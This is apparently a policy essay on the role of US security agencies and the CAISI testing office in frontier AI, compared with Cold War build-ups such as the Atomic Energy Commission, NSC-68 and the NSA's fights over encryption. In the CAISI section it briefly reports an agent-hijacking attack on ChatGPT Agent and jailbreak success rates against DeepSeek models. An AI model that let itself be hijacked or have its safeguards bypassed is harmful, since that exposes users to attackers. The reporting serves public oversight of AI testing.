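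But attitudes changed more slowly than the organisation after the split. Many of the same people moved to the new regulator, and the presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced it. The split also left the weapons plants without an outside safety regulator. The agency that made the weapons went on judging most of its own safety, and the plants badly contaminated their surroundings. Congress didn't create an independent safety board for the plants, the most secret part of the system, until 1988, and the board could recommend changes but not order them.

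Both candidates to lead AI testing have conflicting roles. The NSA's conflict is between attack and defence. The Commerce Department's resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's old conflict between promotion and safety, because Commerce tests AI models through CAISI and also promotes American technology exports. Moving all testing from the NSA to Commerce would replace one conflict with another. A civilian office outside both would avoid these two conflicts, but it would still need the security agencies' secrets to test for some of the worst dangers.

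### CAISI and the NSA since 2025

CAISI has a better public record than its size would suggest. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the office had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The episode shows that a civilian office can do skilled cyber testing, at least when the developer cooperates.

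Later that month, CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. When its testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Budd's letter cites this evaluation and a May 2026 evaluation of a newer DeepSeek model, and argues that they help businesses avoid unsafe software. The evaluations also help American companies sell against a Chinese rival. An office that published mainly on foreign models would be open to the criticism that the Atomic Energy Commission faced, even if its findings were accurate.

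In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, gave CAISI the instruction to stop publishing that Budd questioned in his letter, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Cairncross works in the White House, not at the NSA, so silencing the civilian office was a political decision rather than an intelligence agency's habitual secrecy. Officials had also told CAISI to take down an announcement of its new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI kept testing models internally.

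OpenAI argued for giving CAISI more resources and duties. The company has an interest in the outcome, since a small office with no power over releases is easy for a developer to work with. Other companies may also prefer CAISI if they fear that security officials would slow them down.

By November, CAISI had lost two directors within the year and had no permanent replacement. Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its AI testing institute. Former officials said CAISI's staff had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead officials to soften its findings, while others think closeness to the president might bring it more money. Being in a civilian department gives CAISI little independence if the White House can choose its leaders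 and stop its reports.

The NSA's position grew stronger over the same period. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the NSA and CAISI already had Mythos in April, while CISA did not. CISA got full access only in June, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). The NSA, which attacks networks as well as defending them, therefore had the model about two months before CISA, which only defends them. The White House was still negotiating access with Anthropic in April, so the delay isn't evidence that the NSA held anything back.

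| | CAISI | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Published tests of named models | DeepSeek models, September 2025 and May 2026; officials halted publication in June 2026 | None |
| Access to new models | Agreements with five developers | Mythos by April 2026; sought access to all models |
| Public guidance | Joint incident practices, October 2026 | AI data security advice, May 2025; distillation warning, September 2026; joint incident practices |
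| Money | $10 million a year | Classified |
| Organisation in late 2026 | No permanent director | New AI mission centre planned |

The planned mission centre is part of a wider NSA reorganisation that was due to start in October 2026 and finish in January 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026).

The NSA may well have carried out excellent tests, but outsiders can't see them, and the administration doesn't have to publish the results of its model reviews. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in September that his company had submitted its Astra model for government review and found the process "productive", CBS News reported. But a developer's approval isn't an independent check on the review.

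Secrecy matters for safety research because the science of testing AI agents is still immature. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, gives the example of one that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether it made the right booking, but an agent can make a serious mistake on the way to the right result, so evaluators have to examine every step. Researchers improve such methods by finding faults in one another's work. If government testers discovered that a popular safety test missed half the dangerous behaviour and kept the finding secret, companies and universities would go on relying on the test.

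The White House has restricted access for foreign testers too. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the White House asked the two companies not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. The British institute tested Astra before its release but did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. A short delay might give the United States time to protect its own systems, as an official argued. But if the delay became a refusal, American testers would lose one of the few outside groups able to check their results.

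The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records on the Trump administration's AI testing framework. It reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

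## How the American Cold War build-up became permanent

People who expect security agencies to stay in frontier AI and people who expect them to leave disagree first about whether history shows that a security build-up can last when the main rivals never fight each other. The Cold War does not clearly settle the question. The United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for more than forty years without open war between them, but the largest rise in American spending came during the Korean War, when American troops fought North Korean and Chinese troops and Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft.

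### Demobilization and the atomic exception

After the Second World War, the United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years. Defence spending fell from $83 billion in fiscal 1945 to $9.1 billion in 1948, according to White House historical budget tables (2020).

Congress moved nuclear weapons development from military to civilian control after the war. The Army had built the atomic bomb under wartime powers, and its laboratories and factories needed a peacetime owner. The War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers hold the top posts, but many of the project's scientists lobbied against it. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act created an Atomic Energy Commission run by five civilians, whom the president nominated and the Senate confirmed. It also gave the armed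 forces a liaison committee and set up a joint congressional committee to oversee the work.

Under the act, the government owned nearly all the material that could fuel a bomb and the plants that produced it, but it left nearly all the operations to contractors. When the commission took over on 1 January 1947, it inherited fewer than 4,000 civil servants and about 38,000 contractor employees. The University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

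The contracts helped the laboratories through 1946, when scientists were leaving Los Alamos for universities and nobody could promise the rest that the laboratory would survive. Under the contracts, physicists could work for an academic employer on government money, building a stockpile and testing new designs. In 1952 the commission added a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, also under the University of California.

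Congress later abolished the commission, but both laboratories still design nuclear weapons. They now belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration, and the University of California still helps manage them. The Army ran the Manhattan Project for less than five years, and successor agencies have continued its work for about eighty.

The nuclear part of the build-up is the best evidence that a standing institution can grow without open war. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, during a steep demobilization and three years before the Soviet Union tested a bomb. Legislators were responding to a technology that already existed and that they didn't think they could safely abandon or leave to the market.

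### A new security structure

The National Security Act, which Truman signed on 26 July 1947, placed the Army, the Navy and a new Air Force under a secretary of defence and created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Council. Several of these bodies had wartime forerunners that had worked without a statute. The secretary's position was weak at first because he had a small staff and the services kept much of their independence, so in 1949 Congress strengthened the post and created the Defense Department.

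Hogan's *A Cross of Iron* treats these years as a long argument over what kind of country the United States would become, between officials who believed that a permanent danger required permanent preparation and conservatives who feared high taxes, debt and military influence. Neither side won outright. Congress accepted the new institutions but repeatedly rejected Truman's request for universal military training, and Truman himself held down defence budgets. In 1949 the country had most of the organisations of the later Cold War state but little of its funding.

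The NSA came last, and actual fighting had more to do with its creation. In 1949 the Defense Department set up the Armed Forces Security Agency to unify the services' codebreaking, but the agency lacked the authority to make them cooperate. Its poor performance during the Korean War prompted an official inquiry, and on 24 October 1952 Truman signed a secret memorandum that replaced it with the NSA. The United States would probably have had some kind of codebreaking agency anyway, because it had been intercepting foreign messages since the First World War, but the Korean War gave Truman a reason to overrule the services.

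### NSC-68 and the Korean War

By early 1950 the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb and the Communists had won the civil war in China. On 31 January, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb and asked for a review of American strategy. The National Security Council had few staff, so the State Department's planning office, led by Paul Nitze, did the review. *NSC-68*, a chapter in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes how he produced a seventy-page paper and what happened to it.

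The paper, also called NSC-68, described a worldwide struggle between freedom and slavery and called for the United States and its allies to rebuild their strength. Its long-term aim, a change in the Soviet system without war, was already American policy. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, the new element was a far more militarized approach, with a great increase in conventional and nuclear arms.

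Nitze deliberately left the cost out of the paper. His team had concluded that the country needed to spend about $50 billion a year on security for a number of years, when the whole defence budget was under $14 billion. He admitted in 1953 that other officials would never have agreed to the paper if it had included that figure. He also admitted that only about 1 per cent of its contents needed protection. He had classified it top secret largely to limit who saw the drafts, especially the secretary of defence, Louis Johnson, who had promised Truman he would hold costs down.

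Johnson found out anyway. At a meeting on 22 March 1950, he said he had seen the draft only that morning, refused to hear the conclusions and walked out. Truman received the finished paper on 7 April but did not approve it, because he wanted to restrain defence spending and the programme would have forced him to raise taxes or cut other spending. He had still neither approved nor carried out the plan when North Korea invaded the South on 25 June (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, 2000).

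After that the money came in stages:

- In the summer of 1950, Truman asked Congress for another $10 billion for defence and $4 billion in military aid, most of it for members of NATO, the alliance with Western Europe.
- On 30 September, two weeks after American forces landed successfully at Inchon, he signed NSC-68.
- In December, after China had entered the war, he asked for a further $16.8 billion and declared a national emergency. He also approved a revised version of the paper, NSC 68/4.
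- By April 1951, officials had budgets ready to carry out the revised plan in full.

According to Teaching American History's *NSC 68, United States Objectives and Programs for National Security*, the funding request for the military services rose from less than $13 billion in the spring of 1950 to more than $60 billion in 1951. Much of the new money had little to do with Korea. The Wilson Center's *Korea and the Fear of World War III* describes a strategy of building up forces to defend Europe while seeking an acceptable ceasefire in Asia. Officials feared that the Soviet Union was behind the Chinese intervention and that a world war was close. Because they had aimed the build-up at the Soviet Union, it still had a purpose after the Korean armistice of July 1953.

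### What the spending figures show

At the time, the US fiscal year ended on 30 June. Fiscal 1950 ended five days after the invasion, so its figure is almost entirely prewar spending.

| Fiscal year | Defence spending, share of GDP | Defence spending | Share of all federal spending | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 36.6% | $83.0 billion | 89.5% | End of the Second World War |
| 1948 | 3.5% | $9.1 billion | 30.6% | After demobilization |
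| 1950 | 4.9% | $13.7 billion | 32.2% | Eve of the Korean War |
| 1953 | 13.8% | $52.8 billion | 69.4% | Last year of the Korean War |
| 1968 | 9.1% | $81.9 billion | 46.0% | Height of the Vietnam War |
| 1979 | 4.5% | $116.3 billion | 23.1% | Before the last Cold War build-up |
| 1986 | 6.0% | $273.4 billion | 27.6% | Peak of that build-up |
| 2000 | 2.9% | $294.4 billion | 16.5% | A decade after the Cold War |

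American defence spending as a share of GDP rose by 8.9 percentage points between 1950 and 1953. By 1956, three years after the Korean armistice, it had fallen to 9.7 per cent, so just over half the increase remained. In the Second World War, spending had climbed from 1.7 per cent of GDP in 1940 to 37.0 per cent in 1944, but by 1948 only about a twentieth of that increase remained. The Vietnam War increase was gone by 1971, when spending was back to its 1965 share of GDP.

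Fighting raised military spending but doesn't explain why spending stayed high, since the largest of the three wars left a smaller lasting increase than Korea did. In 1948 the United States had no agreed plan for a long rivalry and was the only nuclear power. By 1953 it had a plan, a nuclear-armed rival, commitments to defend allies in Europe, and institutions that could spend the money.

Two peacetime increases suggest that rivalry alone can raise defence spending noticeably, but by far less than the Korean War did. Spending rose by 1.4 per cent of GDP between 1948 and 1950, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, and by 1.5 per cent between 1979 and 1986. The Korean War rise was about six times as large as either. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and war cut the first one short.

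Defence took a smaller share of the economy in 1979, during the Cold War, than in 1950, and by 2000 its share was below that of 1948. But the economy had grown so much that the smaller share in 1979 bought a far larger military, with spending nearly three times its 1950 level even after adjusting for a tripling of consumer prices. For a standing role, the survival of the organisations matters more than their share of GDP, and by that measure the build-up lasted. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Budget for FY2001* calculates that defence funding fell by a third in real terms between 1985 and 2000, but the National Security Council, the CIA, the Defense Department, the NSA and both weapons laboratories all survived the cuts.

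### Whether the money would have come without Korea

Because of the Korean War, the Cold War is a poor example of a build-up without war. This matters little if Congress would have funded the build-up proposed in NSC-68 anyway. Otherwise, people who predict a large and permanent security role in AI need to explain what would take the place of the Korean War.

Most historians think the Korean War contributed greatly to the build-up. In *The Impact of the Korean War on the Cold War* (1980), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that American policy between 1946 and 1950 was inconsistent, because officials saw a serious Soviet threat and a real risk of war but kept budgets and forces small. He thought the Korean War resolved this contradiction, and that without it the Cold War would probably have gone very differently. The chapter *An Entirely New War* similarly contrasts the limited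 spending of the late 1940s with the mid-1950s, by which time the country had "massively and durably increased its military power". An introduction to essays by Wells, Wiltz and colleagues (1978) still listed a big Pentagon budget among the war's legacies 25 years after the armistice.

Benjamin Fordham argues instead, in *Building the Cold War Consensus* (1998), that the Truman administration had already committed itself to rearmament before the invasion. Some evidence supports this. Truman had asked for the strategic review himself, Secretary of State Dean Acheson supported Nitze, and several military officers had helped to isolate Johnson. Nitze was also planning a public campaign to win over Congress and the voters, which was the purpose of the paper's grand language.

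But support from some senior officials was far from enough to get the build-up funded. In June 1950, the president hadn't signed the paper, his defence secretary opposed it, and its supporters were hiding the cost from colleagues and taxpayers. Even during the war, many politicians wanted to spend less, and Eisenhower won the 1952 election after promising to cut the defence budget. Without the Korean War, spending would most likely have risen moderately, perhaps on the scale of the 1980s increase, and the full programme would have been delayed until some other emergency. Another crisis, over Berlin for example, might have had the same effect as Korea a year or two later.

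Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in response to the Soviet atomic test, five months before the invasion of South Korea prompted the rest of the build-up. He could do so without a war partly because a weapons programme cost far less than a worldwide army, and partly because the Atomic Energy Commission already had laboratories, contractors and a legal charter. This suggests that a government can expand a specialised technical programme out of fear of a rival's progress, but needs a greater shock for general rearmament.

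### Why the institutions lasted

Eisenhower's presidency is the best evidence of how hard the build-up was to reverse. He took office in 1953 wanting lower taxes and a balanced budget, he obtained an armistice in Korea that July, and as a former supreme commander he could hardly be accused of weakness. Yet annual defence spending during his presidency never fell below $42.5 billion, more than three times its level before the Korean War. He saved money mainly by relying more on nuclear weapons and less on soldiers, which gave the atomic laboratories and the Air Force more work.

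In his farewell address on 17 January 1961, President Eisenhower recalled that the United States had once had no armaments industry, because manufacturers switched to weapons when a war required them. By 1961 it had a permanent one, and 3.5 million people worked directly in the defence establishment. Eisenhower accepted that this was necessary, but he warned about the military-industrial complex. He also warned, in a passage less often quoted, that federal money could come to dominate scholars and that policy might become captive to a technical elite.

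The first obstacle to closing these bodies was their legal charters. A president could rearrange the National Security Council's staff but could not abolish the council without Congress. If Congress did repeal a charter, someone else had to take over the work. When it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, it transferred responsibility for every reactor, warhead and laboratory to successor agencies. The NSA is a partial exception because it rested at first on a memorandum that any president could have withdrawn, though Congress passed a law in 1959 giving it special powers over its staff.

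Officials and legislators usually start each annual budget from last year's figure and argue over the change, although Congress can refuse the money altogether. The yearly cycle also gives an agency a regular hearing before committees whose members and staff come to know its programmes. Large projects create a further commitment. Truman requested his biggest increases in 1950 and 1951, but spending didn't peak until fiscal 1953 because ships and aircraft take years to build. Cutting off the money would have meant abandoning them half finished.

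Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos depended on the nuclear programme for most of their jobs, so their representatives in Congress had a strong reason to defend it, whatever they thought about nuclear strategy. The same applied to towns with aircraft factories, shipyards or missile plants. Contractors were also free to lobby and advertise for the programmes, while the agencies' civil servants faced legal limits on doing so.

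Universities developed a similar interest. Stuart Leslie's *The Cold War and American Science* (1993) describes how military contracts paid for laboratories, equipment and graduate students in electronics, aeronautics and related fields at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford University. MIT ended the Second World War as the largest defence contractor outside industry. Through the 1950s the Defense Department supplied about 80 per cent of the federal research budget. Defence work peaked around 1960 at roughly half of all research and development in the country, including privately funded work. Leslie also argues that this money changed what scientists thought worth studying, and therefore what they taught the next generation. That is hard to prove, because nobody can observe the science the country would have done instead.

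During the Vietnam War, student protests led Stanford to give up the Stanford Research Institute in 1970 and MIT to separate from its Instrumentation Laboratory in 1973. Both laboratories continued defence work as independent organisations, with military customers who still wanted the work and staff who knew how to do it.

Careers also tied people to the system. When John Foster Dulles became secretary of state in early 1953, he had few top advisers and no experienced people to fill the middle ranks. He showed little liking for his predecessor's policies in public, but offered Nitze another senior post until Republican senators made the appointment impossible. Nuclear strategy was not yet an established profession, and Nitze had taught himself the subject. By the 1960s, the armed forces, research institutes such as RAND and several universities employed many people who had spent their working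 lives on it. Nitze was still negotiating with the Soviet Union over missiles in the 1980s. These specialists provided continuity between presidents, and their professional standing depended on the problem remaining important.

Secrecy also protected the institutions from criticism. Under the 1959 law, the NSA did not have to disclose how many people it employed or what they did, so outsiders could not easily argue that it had too many. Officials with clearances could answer a critic by referring to facts the critic wasn't allowed to see. NSC-68 stayed secret until 1975, although by Nitze's account hardly any of it needed to be. But secrecy also prevents an agency from advertising its successes, which helps explain why the NSA relied more on the support of presidents and a few committees than on that of the public.

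These mechanisms better explain why the organisations survived than how large their budgets were. Spending rose and fell by large amounts as wars started and ended, but the organisations with charters, staff and local allies survived each cut and were in place for the next increase.

### The same mechanisms in AI

Secrecy has carried over to frontier AI more completely than any other Cold War mechanism. The NSA's benchmark and the testing framework are both unpublished, so a critic would find it hard to argue that the arrangement doesn't work and should end.

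Congress has given the NSA's AI Security Center a legal basis, but by December 2026, eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos, it had passed no law on testing frontier models. That is not unusually slow, since the Atomic Energy Act took almost a year. But Congress is under less pressure to act than it was in 1946, when it had to decide who would own the bomb factories. Frontier models already have owners, who can keep operating while Congress puts off a decision.

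Private ownership also weakens the mechanisms that worked through money and jobs. The government owned Hanford, and General Electric ran it for the government. An AI company owns its models, rents or owns its computers and sells mostly to private customers. If the Defense Department cancelled every contract with the frontier developers, few data centres would close, and nearby towns would be barely affected. Once built, data centres also employ far fewer people than a plutonium works like Hanford. Members of Congress will defend AI investment in their districts, but they can do so without defending the security agencies.

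This could change if Congress pays for the government-owned computing that the Defense Department wants, because AI chips become outdated much faster than reactors or ships. Yearly spending on replacements would give officials, contractors and local politicians a shared interest in the next budget. It would also give opponents frequent chances to end the spending without leaving a large project half-built.

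Government careers in frontier AI are at an early stage, and the best-qualified people mostly work for the companies. Dulles faced a shortage of national security specialists in 1953, and the agencies now face a similar shortage of people who can evaluate advanced models. During the Cold War, the government paid universities and contractors to train thousands of specialists over two decades. NSPM-11's reserve of outside experts is much more modest. But the agencies may stay involved even without a large corps of their own, because they depend on the companies, and intelligence analysts who work with a frontier model every day will want the next one.

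The history of NSC-68 suggests looking at plans that officials have drawn up but not yet carried out. In the spring of 1950, the paper was unapproved, the president was sceptical and the defence budget was $13 billion, so an observer might reasonably have expected little to come of it. Washington has a comparable stock of unused ideas for AI, including compulsory testing, an "AI Force" and government control of computing power. A destructive cyber attack that investigators traced to an AI model could lead the government to adopt one of these, as the invasion of South Korea led it to adopt Nitze's programme.

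The present build-up is also happening during a war, so it will not be a clean test of whether such growth can occur without one. In April 2026, Trump asked Congress for $1.5 trillion in defence spending for fiscal 2027, a 42 per cent increase, while the United States was spending billions of dollars on the war in Iran, according to CBS News' *Trump's 2027 budget asks Congress for $1.5 trillion in defense spending*. Much of the worry about frontier AI concerns China, just as the planners of 1950 worried mainly about the Soviet Union, and the largest request has again come during a war with another country. The NSA's testing role, however, grew out of Biden's orders and the alarm over Mythos, so its origin looks more like the decision to build the hydrogen bomb than the rearmament that followed Korea.

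## Build-ups that ended, shrank or lost control

Most of the security institutions that the United States founded between 1946 and 1952 still exist. Other build-ups, however, slowed while the rivalry behind them continued, shrank when the rivalry ended, or closed without reaching their goal. The NSA once tried to steer a commercial technology and largely failed, although it kept its budget and staff.

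### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany began its naval build-up in 1898, when its parliament passed a law providing for a fleet of 19 battleships. A second law in 1900 doubled the number to 38. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy office, believed that Britain would avoid a fight even with a smaller fleet if it was strong enough to cripple the Royal Navy. The laws fixed the number of ships and the age at which the navy would replace each one, so they committed later parliaments to decades of building.

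Britain responded by building faster and better. HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service in 1906, made every older battleship obsolete and the naval race more expensive. In 1909, after a public scare about German shipbuilding, the British government ordered eight large warships in one programme and raised taxes on the wealthy to pay for them and for old-age pensions. The German government found it much harder to raise money. It relied heavily on customs duties and taxes on goods, and conservatives in parliament blocked a wider inheritance tax that same year.

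Germany slowed its naval building even though negotiations with Britain failed. In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek cuts in the German programme, but the Germans wanted a promise of British neutrality in return, and he returned without an agreement. The German naval law of 1908 had provided for four large ships a year until 1911 and two a year after that, and the last naval law, in 1912, added only three battleships. By then German leaders were more worried about a land war with France and Russia, and in 1913 they enlarged the army by more than 100,000 men. Naval spending fell from more than half of army spending in 1911 to about a third in 1913.

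Germany had the world's second-largest navy when war began in 1914. After Germany's defeat, its crews sank most of the interned fleet at Scapa Flow in Scotland, and the peace treaty limited the navy to 15,000 men. Nobody can know how the race would have ended in peacetime, since Britain and Germany were both still building ships in 1914. But a statute, a long-term plan and the Kaiser's enthusiasm had not been enough to keep the navy growing once the army had a more urgent claim on the same money.

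### Sweden's armed neutrality

Sweden stayed out of both world wars and joined no military alliance until NATO in 2024. Because it expected to defend itself alone, it spent about 4 per cent of GDP on defence in the early 1960s. It built its own fighter aircraft and could mobilise around 800,000 people, about a tenth of the population.

Sweden also considered building an atomic bomb. The work began in 1945 at a new defence research institute, and in 1954 the supreme commander publicly called for nuclear weapons. Swedish planners hoped to use reactors that would produce both electricity and plutonium. The governing Social Democrats disagreed among themselves, so in the late 1950s they put off the decision. Researchers were allowed to study how to protect the country from nuclear attack but not to design a bomb. This limit was hard to enforce, because working out what a bomb would do to a shelter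 requires knowing a good deal about the bomb.

Postponing the decision in effect ended the programme. During the 1960s many officers concluded that a bomb would take money they needed for aircraft and other conventional weapons, and public support fell. Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Two years later it abandoned the nearly finished Marviken reactor, which had never been fuelled, and the remaining weapons research ended in 1972. The institute survived, and some of its experts turned to detecting other countries' nuclear tests, which made Sweden influential in talks on a test ban.

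The rest of the Swedish military shrank after the Cold War. Defence spending fell from about 2.5 per cent of GDP in 1990 to about 1 per cent in the late 2010s. The government closed most of the army's regiments, removed the permanent garrison from the Baltic island of Gotland in 2005 and suspended conscription in 2010. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Sweden brought back the garrison and conscription, and by 2024 it was spending more than 2 per cent of GDP again. Rebuilding was slow because the army had lost officers, barracks and equipment as well as money.

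In 2008, when Sweden's armed forces were close to their weakest, parliament passed a law that let the country's signals intelligence agency intercept internet and telephone traffic in cables crossing the border. Intelligence work costs much less than an army, and terrorism and cyber attacks had given it new targets.

### The American drawdown after 1991

As American defence funding fell at the end of the Cold War, the number of active-duty troops dropped from about 2 million in 1990 to 1.4 million in 2000, and the nuclear stockpile shrank from roughly 21,000 warheads to 10,500. Intelligence agencies lost nearly a quarter of their posts during the 1990s.

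The nuclear weapons laboratories appeared to be in the most trouble. They had spent almost fifty years designing and testing new warheads. The United States held its last nuclear test in September 1992, Congress then imposed a moratorium, and the armed forces had no new warheads on order. With the Soviet Union gone, the government had a good opportunity to close one of the laboratories if it wanted to.

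In 1993, Congress told the Energy Department to find a way of looking after existing nuclear warheads without testing them. As warheads age, their explosives break down, their electronics fail and their plutonium changes slowly as it decays. Under the programme, called stockpile stewardship, technicians take some warheads apart each year to look for damage. Scientists run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and use supercomputers to calculate how an ageing part would affect the weapon, checking the calculations against data from old tests. The laboratory directors then report on whether the weapons are still safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to resume testing.

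This task has no natural end, because warheads keep aging and are inspected again each year. The Livermore laboratory now has more than 9,500 staff. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratories, had about 65,000 contractor employees in 2024. The Atomic Energy Commission inherited 38,000 in 1947, though its duties were narrower.

Critics saw stewardship as a concession made to win the laboratories' consent to a test ban, which President Clinton wanted and would have struggled to get through the Senate if their directors opposed it. They were probably partly right, but as long as the United States kept thousands of warheads, somebody had to make sure they worked and wouldn't go off by accident, and only the laboratories had the knowledge to do so. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 anyway, and the programme continued.

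### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The closest American precedent for a military programme in advanced AI came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays companies and universities to work on risky technology. The programme's original plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), estimated the cost at about $600 million for the first five years. The agency wanted machines that could see, understand speech and reason. To involve all three services, it chose to demonstrate these abilities in a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system to help manage a naval battle.

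The plan was funded partly because President Reagan was increasing defence spending to put pressure on the Soviet Union, and partly because Japan had announced a national project to build a "Fifth Generation" of intelligent computers. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, think that Japan alarmed many members of Congress more than the Soviet Union did. DARPA commissioned their history but later withdrew its support and never gave them full access to its records, so the book is more independent than an official history but has some gaps.

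The plan combined two incompatible ideas about research. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, imagined a pyramid in which better chips would make new kinds of computer possible, those computers would run more capable AI software, and useful applications would come out at the top. He wanted to follow whatever research was going well. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted a timetable because he thought Congress and the armed services would pay only for products with delivery dates. Both men left in 1985. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme.

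Budget cuts made the disagreement worse. The branch working on parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors, had hoped for $40 million in 1986 but got $24 million after a law to reduce the federal deficit took effect. Funding for the whole programme fell from $132 million in fiscal 1988 to below $100 million by 1990. Roland and Shiman put the total from 1983 to 1993 at just over $1 billion, using accounts they obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Secret money also moved in and out of the programme, but a former DARPA manager told them the amounts roughly cancelled out.

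DARPA never announced that Strategic Computing had failed. It stopped publishing annual reports after 1988, and its director didn't mention the programme by name at the 1990 budget hearings. The name disappeared from the agency's telephone directory in 1991, and the programme formally ended on 30 June 1993. By then managers had moved its most successful part, parallel computing, into a government-wide effort called High Performance Computing, which aimed at fast scientific calculation rather than machine intelligence.

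The results were mixed. DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle, and no pilot's assistant had entered service by the end of the 1990s. The main disappointment was expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. Engineers could write one for a particular job but never produced the general version the plan depended on. But the Navy got two useful planning systems, and speech recognition met or exceeded its targets. Roland and Shiman also repeat, without endorsing it, a claim that a program for planning military transport saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the initiative had spent on AI.

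The initiative failed as an attempt to build intelligent machines for the armed forces by a set date. *Computer technology*, a 2003 review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that calling the initiative a failure would be misleading, because its aims were so varied and the benefits of such research can take decades to appear. This is fair as a judgement of the research.

The Defense Department kept funding computing after Strategic Computing ended. GAO's *High Performance Computing* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, puts DARPA's budget for the successor effort at $275 million in fiscal 1993, more than two and a half times what Strategic Computing had received in 1990. In 1996 Intel, whose parallel machines the initiative had helped to fund, built the first computer to pass a trillion calculations a second. The computer went to a nuclear weapons laboratory that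 needed it for stockpile stewardship. DARPA returned to self-driving vehicles in 2004 with a prize race across the Mojave Desert.

Strategic Computing was easy to close because few people outside the research community depended on it. It had no statute of its own, and most officers could do their jobs as before once it ended. DARPA also expects to end programmes. By some estimates, about 85 per cent of its projects fail, and it moves the money elsewhere.

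### The fight over cryptography

Until the 1970s the NSA had little competition in cryptography, the science of codes. That changed as banks and computer companies began to need encryption and university researchers published powerful new methods. To keep its ability to read foreign messages, the agency tried to influence commercial encryption in three ways.

The build-up began in the 1970s, when the NSA gave confidential advice on the Data Encryption Standard, which the government approved in 1977 and banks adopted widely. The standard used a 56-bit key, a string of 56 ones and zeros, and outside experts suspected that the agency had wanted the key short enough to break. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine that found such a key in less than three days.

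The second method was the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993. Manufacturers would put the chip into telephones to encrypt calls with a secret NSA algorithm. The chip also sent a block of data with each call, from which investigators could recover the encryption key. Two government bodies would each hold half of the code needed to read that block, and would release the halves only to officials with legal authority. The government hoped that its own purchases would create a market, but few others wanted a telephone designed to let the American government listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could send a false block that kept the call encrypted but prevented investigators from recovering the key. The Clipper program was defunct by 1996.

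Export controls lasted longest. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and the NSA advised on which products could leave the country. In the early 1990s companies could usually export software only with keys of 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion (2^88) times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one. Many companies didn't want to write and support two versions of a product, so the export rule also weakened the encryption Americans used at home.

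The controls failed because encryption is easy to copy. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. His supporters later exported the source code legally by printing it as a book. Foreign companies also sold strong encryption, so American companies complained that the controls lost them customers without making anyone's messages easier to read. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled that the controls on source code violated free speech, though the court then agreed to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length, subject to a technical review.

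The civilian standards laboratory also changed its methods, holding an open competition to replace the old standard. Researchers from many countries attacked one another's designs, and in 2000 the laboratory chose one by two Belgians. The NSA later approved it for protecting top-secret American information.

Losing this fight did the NSA little lasting harm. It still intercepted foreign messages and protected government codes, and it grew after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013, its yearly budget was about $10.8 billion. The agency had given up most of its open control over encryption but still tried to weaken it. The leaked documents described a programme of about $250 million a year to influence commercial products so that the agency could break into them. In the same period, in 2006, the standards laboratory approved a suspect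 random-number method.

### What separated lasting roles from passing ones

| Case | What shrank or ended | Main reasons | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| German naval build-up, 1898–1914 | Growth slowed after 1911 | Cost, British building, the army's needs | The second-largest navy, until defeat in war |
| Swedish bomb research, 1945–1972 | The weapons option | Delay, cost, public opposition, the 1968 treaty | The research institute and its skill in detecting tests |
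| Swedish forces after 1990 | More than half of defence spending as a share of GDP | The end of the Soviet threat | A small force and a stronger signals intelligence agency |
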